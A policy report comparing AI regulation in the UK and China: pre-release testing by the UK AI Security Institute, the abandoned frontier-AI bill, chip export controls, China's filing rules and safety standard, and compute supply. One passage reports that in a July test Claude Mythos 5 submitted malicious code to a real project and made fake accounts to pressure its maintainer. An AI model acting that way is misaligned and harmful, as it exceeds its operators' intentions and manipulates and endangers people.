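The UK began requiring licences for exports of the fastest AI chips in April 2024, nineteen months before the EU. It has no statute on training or releasing large AI models. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only if their developers agree. The Labour Party promised binding rules for these developers before it won the 2024 election, but its government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

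### What the AI Security Institute tests

The previous, Conservative government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside a ministry, and no Act of Parliament sets out its powers. The minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that it had tested more than 30 models by June 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

The tests look for abilities that could do serious harm. They cover cyberattacks, the construction of biological and chemical weapons, and the risk that people lose control of a model, according to evidence that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave MPs in July (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In one series, the institute measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete. According to Narayan's September statement to Parliament, that length had doubled every five months since late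 2024 (about fivefold growth a year), and the newest models were ahead of the trend (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

The institute shares its findings with developers, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. Lloyd said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. The institute can therefore make a model safer without legal power, if the developer accepts its findings and has time to act on them.

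The testing itself carries risks. Narayan's statement lists the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that reported AI agents exceeding their operators' intentions in summer 2026. In a July test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

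### What happens if a company refuses?

A company that refuses testing faces no legal consequence. The institute cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. When an MP suggested to Narayan that the UK could not stop models from being released, he replied, "We cannot stop those models".

In 2024 some developers refused to let the institute test their models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at the UK's AI summit the previous November, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name the developers that had refused. Bad publicity is about the strongest sanction for breaking a voluntary agreement.

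Access has improved since then. Narayan told MPs that the institute had evaluated all the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the United States could do so before release. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said the institute was the only non-American government organisation to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing when Anthropic gave a small group early access.

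Early access does not guarantee a thorough test. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, pointed out at the July hearing that the institute could not verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. The institute had produced only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed Maynard's conclusion and offered the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations". Both may be right, because the institute can complete a full set of tests before the developer has settled on its safeguards.

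The American government can also obstruct British access to models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said at the same hearing that the United States had delayed access to some advanced models in recent weeks. During that period, the White House was reportedly deciding which companies could use the newest models. Even if a British statute required a developer to hand over a model, the White House could still refuse consent.

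Narayan called the UK's ability to get access "very tenuous". Tarassenko worries that a future government could close the institute overnight. He proposed a bill to make the institute an independent statutory body, but the bill did not win a place in the ballot that gives such bills time in Parliament.

### What became of the frontier-AI bill?

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the commitment, but the King's Speech of May 2026 left it out. In the Lords debate a few weeks later, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called it a manifesto commitment "abandoned without explanation".

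Lloyd, speaking for the government in the same debate, said that AI has so many applications that the regulators who already know each sector should oversee most systems at the point of use. In January 2026 the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. Under this approach, a medicines regulator can check an AI tool that doctors use, but nobody is responsible for checking a general-purpose model before its release. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, objected that the serious risks of models such as Claude Mythos arise during development, before any sector regulator becomes involved.

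In July Narayan argued that the UK already had what a statute was meant to achieve, because it had obtained models before release by building expertise that companies valued. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained them through legislation. He did not rule out a statute later, but said ministers should judge it by whether it improved on what the UK had already achieved.

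This is the government's best argument, because a legal duty could lead companies to hand over only what the law requires. But the argument has been weaker since August, when the European Commission gained the power to demand access to models. The Commission prefers to start with talks, which suggests that a regulator can cooperate with companies while having the power to compel them.

Narayan also argued that blocking American models would achieve little while capable Chinese models are freely available. This is a stronger objection to a power to stop releases than to a duty to report incidents or grant access. The institute can download and test an open Chinese model without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release.

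Narayan's argument in the autumn was less convincing. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he said at the Labour conference that the UK had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

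John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on its own or licensed material, and one that uses other people's work without a licence risks a civil lawsuit rather than a ban. The closest British test so far is Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence that it took place in the UK. Even if copyright law kept developers from training in Britain, it would not make models from California any safer for British users.

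On 12 October the government announced what the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls "a suite of measures". They include "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. They did not fill the gap left by the missing bill. Five weeks later, the committee that had questioned Narayan, now with a longer name, confirmed that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including these:

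- The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Developers have no duty to report incidents.
- Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims.
- The government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model.

The committee suggested several remedies, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. By convention, the government replies to such reports within two months, so its reply is due in January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" on AI.

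### Training runs and data centres

No UK law sets a training-compute threshold or makes developers report their training runs. A company that trained a model in Britain with more than 10^25 operations would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to offer the model in the EU, but would not have to tell the British government.

So far this has mattered little, because the UK has little computing power. Narayan told MPs that the United States had 75% of the world's data-centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table". But he also said he had negotiated to bring 100,000 AI chips to the UK, which he called the largest deployment in Europe. If these were H100s running in a single cluster at 40% utilisation, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days. The chips may be split between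 several sites, but a lack of hardware will not prevent large training runs in the UK for long.

Government policy on data centres mainly encourages companies to build them. In areas called AI growth zones, the government speeds up planning decisions and permits. Narayan said the zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment with very little public money. Byrne raised the criticism that the zones mostly benefit American companies, which get cheaper electricity there. Narayan replied that Britain could not build its own AI companies without computing power in the country.

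The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Commons in June, would require providers of important services to manage cyber and physical risks. As introduced, it covers large data centres. It is meant to keep services running, so the government would not learn from it which customers were training large models.

### The chip entry of April 2024

British export controls changed much faster. In April 2024 the government added three entries to the Export Control Order 2008, covering semiconductors, quantum computers and industrial 3D printing. The UK adopted them alongside like-minded countries, according to Mondaq's *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies*.

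The item for AI chips was PL9013.a.4. It required a licence for exports to any destination if a chip met two conditions:

- It had a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The government aimed the entry at chips "most suitable for AI training", according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025), a notice from the British licensing authority. The condition on data transfer fits that aim, because developers split a large training run across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. But the United States had dropped the same condition less than five months earlier, because Nvidia had got round it with chips such as the H800.

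The H800 therefore needed no British licence under the new entry, although it still needed an American one. The current British entry, in force since December 2025, no longer has the condition on data transfer.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Entry of April 2024 | Entry of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nvidia H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
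| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 128 | Not covered | Covered |

By dropping the condition on data transfer, the government closed the gap for the H800 and also extended the control to some consumer products. One of these is the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers. Its slow links make it a poor choice for very large training runs, but its arithmetic is fast enough to exceed the limit.

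### Two changes in 2025

The government changed the entry twice in 2025. Its *NTE 2025/13* (2025) announced "administrative amendments" to the entry's technical parameters from 20 May but did not specify them. On 16 December, the government deleted PL9013 and moved its contents to the dual-use list that the UK had retained from EU law after Brexit. According to a table in the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), the chip entry became 3A501.a.16 and the entry for computers containing such chips became 4A507.

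The government probably removed the condition on data transfer in May, since it described the December step as a move. The notice announcing the May change also referred to "digital processing" chips, which fits the current wording. That wording covers only digital processing units, while the 2024 entry also covered analogue ones. If the condition was removed in May, "administrative" was a misleading description of an amendment that brought the H800 under export control.

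The December move was related to Northern Ireland, where the EU's dual-use rules apply directly. When the EU added AI chips to its list on 15 November 2025, exporters in Northern Ireland and Great Britain had to work with differently organised lists. The government wanted to "avoid regulatory divergence between Great Britain and Northern Ireland", according to the explanatory memorandum quoted by Baker McKenzie.

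The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) copies the EU's text so closely that it repeats the EU's mistaken 16-bit example. The 2024 British entry gave a correct example, in which two processors that each perform 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second have a combined TPP of 6,400.

The two lists can also diverge again. The EU expanded the heading that includes the chip entry on 20 November 2026, and the change applies automatically in Northern Ireland. Ministers have to make new regulations for Great Britain, and in 2025 those regulations took effect a month after the EU's.

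Even so, ministers can change export controls far more easily than they could regulate AI developers, because the Export Control Act 2002 lets them amend the lists by regulation. They made *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) on 28 April, and the changes took effect 22 days later. For the December changes they used the "made negative" procedure, in which regulations stand unless Parliament votes to annul them. The UK Parliament's *Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2025* (2025) shows that this process ended on 12 January 2026, four weeks after the new chip entry took effect. Binding duties on AI developers would probably need a new Act, which both Houses would have to debate and pass.

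### Controls on know-how

Britain makes few advanced chips but has a strong chip design industry, so controls on know-how may matter more there than controls on the chips themselves. The 2024 rules required a licence to export the technology for developing or producing a listed chip, including by email, as the EU's rules now do. The government did not move this item to the dual-use list separately in December 2025, presumably because the list already had a general entry for the technology behind listed electronics.

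The control covers only information that is "peculiarly responsible" for taking a chip past the performance limit. This matters for companies such as Arm, in Cambridge, which license designs for parts of chips and leave customers to combine them. The plans for a complete AI chip would clearly need a licence, but the design of a processor core that also works in much slower chips might not.

Even before the chip entry, controls on know-how led the British company Arm to give up a sale in China. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs to Alibaba, because it expected the British and American governments to refuse the licences.

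A separate British control, originally PL9013.d.2 and now 3E505, covers the technology for making any chip with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch whose gate turns the current through a channel on or off. The gate covers three sides of the channel in the previous generation of advanced chips and surrounds it in the newest ones. Surrounding the channel reduces current leakage and lets manufacturers make the transistor smaller. The control applies however slow the chip is, so it can cover a phone processor as well as an AI chip.

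The 2024 text specifically included process recipes, which are the settings for a single manufacturing step, such as the temperature and gases in an etching chamber. It exempted know-how for maintaining machines, as well as process design kits, the software that a foundry gives its customers so that their designs suit its factory. Without the exemption for these kits, a British designer might have needed a licence to share one with a colleague abroad.

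No British factory produces chips with gate-all-around transistors, so the control mainly affects researchers, consultants and toolmakers. The government also listed some of the machines used to make these transistors, including etching equipment that can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Manufacturers use this etching to clear the space around the channel before they add the gate.

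A foreign company could also obtain know-how by buying the British firm that has it. Hogan Lovells' *New export controls* notes that ministers must clear certain acquisitions of semiconductor companies in advance under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a Bristol firm that makes chip-design software. It also ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a factory in Newport, Wales.

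### Penalties and enforcement

A company that exports listed goods without a licence can face prosecution or pay a settlement to HMRC, the tax and customs authority. The most serious offences carry up to ten years in prison. In May 2025, the government raised the maximum fine for certain lesser offences from £1,000 to £2,500, which is a small fraction of the price of one H100 chip.

Settlements can be much larger. In February 2025 HMRC received £3,231,762.40 for unlicensed exports of strategic goods, according to Strong & Herd's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. The payment shows that HMRC pursues exporters who break licensing rules, but Strong & Herd do not link it to AI chips, so it is weak evidence of how strictly the authorities enforce the chip entry. Licence refusals would be no easier to interpret than in the EU, because exporters usually also need American approval.

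### How closely does the UK resemble the United States?

The UK and the US have very similar formal policies. Both require licences to export advanced chips, and neither has a national statute on training or releasing large models. Both governments ask developers to let them test models, but do not require it.

But the British chip control affects far fewer sales. Unlike American law, it does not apply to chips that TSMC ships from Taiwan to customers in Asia, or to computing time that Chinese companies rent. Britain also has few chips of its own to control.

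As in the EU, sales of American chips to China also need an American licence, so the British licence matters only if the United States would allow the sale. That could change if the government's industrial policy works. Narayan wants British companies to make chips for running AI models within three to five years, and the fastest of these could fall under the entry.

The United States is home to most of the leading AI developers and chooses not to bind them by federal law. The UK has no such law either, but it has fewer leading developers to bind. According to Narayan, none of the companies whose models the institute tests is British or trains its models in Britain, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British law that applied only to local training runs would therefore cover few important models. To regulate the others, the UK would have to follow the EU and impose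 duties on anyone who offers a model in its market. The British market is smaller than the EU's, so a developer would lose less by staying out of it.

The United States also has more control over developers in practice than the UK, through state laws and White House reviews. The UK has no comparable regional laws, and its government has had to wait for access to some of the newest models.

Chip licensing is legally binding in the UK and testing is voluntary, but this difference has only a modest effect because the chip licence rarely decides a sale on its own. The control on know-how gives the UK more independent influence. If a British company develops a design without American technology or software, the British government alone may decide whether the design can be exported to China.

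## What does China's algorithm filing check?

China's algorithm filing gives the internet regulator a description of how an online service selects or generates content. Generative AI services must complete a separate, stricter filing before they open to the public. Both filings apply to services that could influence public opinion, regardless of how much compute the developer used. The test for the stricter filing mostly measures whether a model's answers are acceptable under Chinese law and politics.

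### Two filings with the same name

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs both the algorithm filing and a separate filing for generative AI services. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes the first as older and the second as newer, with some overlap. They are easy to confuse because Chinese uses the same word, *bei'an*, for both. The 2023 rules on generative AI also refer providers back to the 2022 algorithm filing, and the CAC developed the separate filing in practice. A company with a public chatbot usually needs both.

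Apps that merely use someone else's approved model go through a lighter procedure, which the CAC calls registration.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Recommendation algorithms, 2022 | Generative AI services, 2023 | Generative AI services, 2023 |
| Who needs it | Providers of algorithms that recommend or generate content | Providers that offer their own or an adapted model to the public | Providers of apps that call a filed model |
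| Who decides | The CAC or its provincial office | The CAC, after an application through its local office | The local office |
| Usual time | Up to 30 working days | 2–5 months | 2–3 months |

### Filing an algorithm

The 2022 rules cover algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches, or assign work such as deliveries (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). In January 2023, the rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made text, images, sound and video, extended the filing duty. Both the provider of such a service and the companies that supply its technology now have to file, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

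A short-video app in Beijing would go through these steps:

1. The company checks whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Regulations from 2018 apply these labels to forums, chat groups, short video and livestreams, and to other services through which people can express themselves publicly or organise.
2. Within 10 working days of starting the service, it submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to make public.
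3. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses and gives the reason.
4. The company displays the number in its app. It reports any change to the filed information within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

A company can therefore launch its app before filing, and the rules let the authorities refuse a filing only if paperwork is missing. The authorities can also assess the algorithm themselves and order the company to correct problems by a deadline. A company that doesn't file gets a warning first. If it still refuses to file, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). They cancel any filing obtained with false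 documents.

The public entries contain very little information. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, found that anyone who knew a company's product could more or less guess the contents of its entry. But the filing system's user manual showed that companies also had to give the regulator, the CAC, detailed attributes of the algorithm, which it does not publish.

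### Getting approval for a chatbot

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that the public cannot use, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Their filing requirement has the same public-opinion trigger as the algorithm filing, and a chatbot that answers questions from anyone will normally meet that trigger.

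Suppose a company in Hangzhou adapts an open model and wants to offer it as a chat app. It has to finish the model first, because the CAC reviews only complete models. The company then tests the model and submits an application to the CAC's local office, including a safety assessment, terms of service, rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and test questions. The local office examines the application and passes it to the national CAC for a decision.

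The Measures set no deadline for that decision. It usually takes two to five months, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 filings. In Beijing, which had the most filed models of any Chinese city, officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months by advising companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

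A company that is refused can try again. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials put batches of questions to companies' models during the review. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the paper that the company's model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its competitors for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after several months. Under the 2022 rules, the regulator explains a refusal within 30 working days, but this process leaves companies to guess what the regulator wants.

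A company that launches without approval faces penalties under China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn the company, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Foreign companies have to file too. In July 2026 the regulator announced filings for seven phone-based services, including Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones, according to Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Apple had launched these features in the United States in October 2024. The filing may not explain the whole delay, but Apple could not offer the features to the Chinese public without it.

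### What the test measures

Companies assess their models against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is not legally binding in itself. However, Legal 500 notes that regulators widely refer to such standards when judging whether a company complies with the law. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

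The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
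| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Unsuitable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose how to distribute the other 870. It also writes two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model must refuse to answer and one that it must not refuse. It updates all three sets at least once a month.

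| Test | Questions sampled | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. But the standard applies the 90% requirement to the model's answers before any filtering, so a company can't pass by putting a keyword filter in front of a badly trained model.

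A general-purpose model must also answer questions about China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that refused every question about the Communist Party would fail that part of the test. The developer has to train the model to recognise which questions it should refuse and to answer the rest acceptably.

The standard also covers training data. A company has to sample every source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% must pass.

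A few requirements deal with ordinary computer security. Companies must check the model for backdoors, fix weaknesses in the code they use, and keep the computers used for training separate from those that run the model. In its introduction, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

The 31 risks don't include the ability to help build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. An answer explaining how to grow a pathogen would presumably fail the test because it threatens health or national security. But the standard doesn't measure whether the instructions would work, which the UK's AI Security Institute tries to find out. A 90% pass rate is also a poor measure for such a danger, since one usable set of instructions could be enough.

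### Is there a Chinese compute threshold?

No national Chinese rule or standard appears to set a training-compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on generative AI, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), again bases the filing requirement on a service's ability to shape opinion or mobilise people.

Unlike the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, China's filing requirement does not depend on how much compute was used to train a model. A tutoring firm that fine-tunes a model with a billion parameters and offers it to the public as a chatbot has to file, even though the training may have taken less than a day on a few chips. A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations does not have to file if only its own staff use it. The EU's strictest duties would apply only to the larger model, and only if the AI Act covered its use.

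The regulator can still learn something about training. The application for a generative AI filing reportedly asks what computing resources the developer used. In an inspection under the 2023 Measures, officials can demand the source, type and size of the training data. If they also know the number of parameters, they can estimate the training compute. But they would get this information when a company wanted to launch a service, or later. No rule requires a company to report a training run before it starts.

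An earlier version of the safety standard, issued in February 2024 and translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), included an assessment of supply-chain security for the hardware and software behind a model. The assessment concerned whether a provider could rely on its suppliers, not how much computing the provider did. Separate rules steer some Chinese buyers towards domestic chips.

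Proposals for an AI law don't contain a figure either. China's parliament put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. A 2024 proposal by scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, which has no legal force, would place foundation models under special supervision once their computing power, parameters or use reached "a certain level", without specifying that level.

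Some local governments do consider the scale of training when they award subsidies. Qian reports that Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan, about $7 million, for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on that much data would take 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the amount of compute at which the EU normally begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

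### New law and the move towards catastrophic risk

China's 2025 amendments to its Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 is the law's first provision on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research while improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also treats computing power as infrastructure that the state should help build. Legal 500 notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies, though it gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the law to 10 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum in the algorithm rules.

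Another measure, in force since March 2026, comes closer to regulating research. It requires organisations to set up ethics committees, which review most of their AI activities. Outside experts may also have to review certain projects, including systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI where safety is at stake. An ethics committee can review a project long before public launch, but its members work within an organisation that may want the project to go ahead.

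China's clearest official statement on catastrophic risk is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. Version 2.0 covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. Those criteria could identify a dangerous model better than a compute total, but a regulator would need tests to apply them.

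Some Chinese researchers already run such tests. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with warning levels for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. The laboratory also tested leading models against it. The CAC has not required such test results for filing.

That could change. On 3 November 2026, officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, presented plans for AI, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up a comprehensive AI law. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press coverage, the government is also preparing safety standards that would apply from the development stage and address the risk of AI escaping human control. The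 planned law would cover computing power, data and algorithms. Officials gave no date or figures, and it might promote data centres without limiting or monitoring training.

Courts may put pressure on developers sooner. In an opinion issued in autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court adopted fault-based liability for generative AI software, so a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. Yablonskaya (2026) also reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This gives companies a reason to test for dangers that the filing does not cover, although a court would usually consider those dangers only after harm had occurred.

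### How many services have filed?

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. The regulator approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it approved in all of 2025.

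The pace also rose during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 filings completed by the CAC in January and February. The CAC completed 133 in September and October. Of those 133, three were for AI that runs on phones and one was for a service that imitates human company. Rules in force since July 2026 require such services to disclose that they are AI and to guard against emotional dependence.

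Recent totals for the algorithm filing are less certain. Qian's 6,000 records, which run to November 2025, cover both kinds of generative AI procedure as well as deep-synthesis algorithms. Subtracting the 1,183 services and apps on the CAC's lists at the end of 2025 leaves more than 4,800 algorithms. Ordinary recommendation algorithms would add to that total.

The counts are a poor measure of how many strong models China has. All versions of DeepSeek's main model share a single entry, while a hospital's question-and-answer assistant can have its own. Local subsidies also inflate the counts. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The 5 million yuan reward is 50 times the maximum fine under the algorithm rules, so it may give a company in Xuhui more reason to file than the fine does.

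In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI services that had not filed, had weak safety checks, used improper training data or failed to label AI-made content. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. The number of products was more than six times the number of services and apps on the CAC's two lists. The campaign covered several kinds of violation, so not all of these products lacked a filing, but many companies had evidently launched products without following the rules.

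### Strict gate or content control?

On paper, China has the strictest pre-release check of the four jurisdictions. Developers in the EU, the UK and the United States don't legally need a regulator's permission to release a general-purpose model. In China, a public chatbot needs a number from the regulator before it launches, and according to Qian, this rule covers all public-facing models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) says the older algorithm registry grew into a cornerstone of the country's AI governance.

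The check also makes companies wait months, remove sources from their training data and retrain models that fail. Apple's long wait suggests that even a very large foreign company can't avoid the process. Judged by what companies have had to do, the Chinese filing has so far affected products more than the EU's model rules have.

But the same registry looks much weaker as a control on powerful AI. Qian explains that it exists to monitor how AI affects public debate and social stability in China. It does not cover military research, companies' internal systems, services offered only abroad or most updates. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, came under the company's existing entry for V3. Under the safety standard, a company should repeat its own assessment after an important update, but the regulator does not normally conduct a new review. A developer can therefore obtain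 approval for a modest model and later replace it with a far more capable one.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang goes further, arguing that Chinese AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the government supports its growth. The rewards for filing and the exemption for research fit her view. The April campaign fits it less well, because a government interested only in growth would have little reason to act against 14,000 products.

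Controlling information was a central aim of the early rules, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks they also gave officials tools and experience that they could use for other purposes. The CAC can already legally inspect a model, has staff who test it with questions, and can keep it off the market. It could screen for help with biological weapons by adding a test to the standard, without a new AI law. The UK institute already runs such tests but cannot stop a release.

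Adding that test would not extend the filing to models that the public never uses, and it would catch a dangerous update only if the regulator also reviewed new versions. The evidence therefore supports both descriptions, for different stages of a model's life. The filing is a strict requirement for new public services, and it mostly checks content. For training, internal use and later versions, China's binding national rules leave most decisions to the developer. The main exception is the ethics committees of 2026.

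## How does China respond to chip denial, and what does it restrict in turn?

China is the main target of American chip controls. Its government decides which foreign chips companies may import, steers companies towards Chinese chips and subsidises new computing capacity. It also controls exports of metals, magnets and know-how that foreign chipmakers, carmakers and armed forces need. It suspended the broadest of these export rules in November 2025 as part of a truce with the United States, and the suspensions now run until January 2027.

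### How short of compute is China?

The research group Epoch AI expects the AI chip output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. It measures output in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's TPP as a multiple of the H100's.

| | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026, in H100-equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 | Nvidia: 23 million |
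| A leading AI data centre, in H100-equivalents | Huawei's Horinger site: 81,000 | SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest: about 1.1 million |
| Power capacity of all data centres | More than 24 gigawatts | United States: 56 gigawatts |

The power figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) and include data centres that do no AI work. China has more than 40% as much data-centre power capacity as the United States, so it is mainly short of chips. Its chip designers other than Huawei are too small to close the chip gap.

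The figure for Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an estimate from satellite images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) works out how much power each building could use from the size and number of cooling units, then infers which chips are inside from Huawei's sales. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together have about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The range for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

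Horinger is still large enough to train a leading model. At 40% utilisation, its chips would perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 36 days. Even at the bottom of the range, they would take 81 days. Huawei's chips probably achieve lower utilisation than Nvidia's, and the site serves many customers. But the shortage limits how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve more than it limits their ability to train one.

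High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with memory from several sources:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and smuggled memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
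| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory that the American controls were meant to keep out of China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

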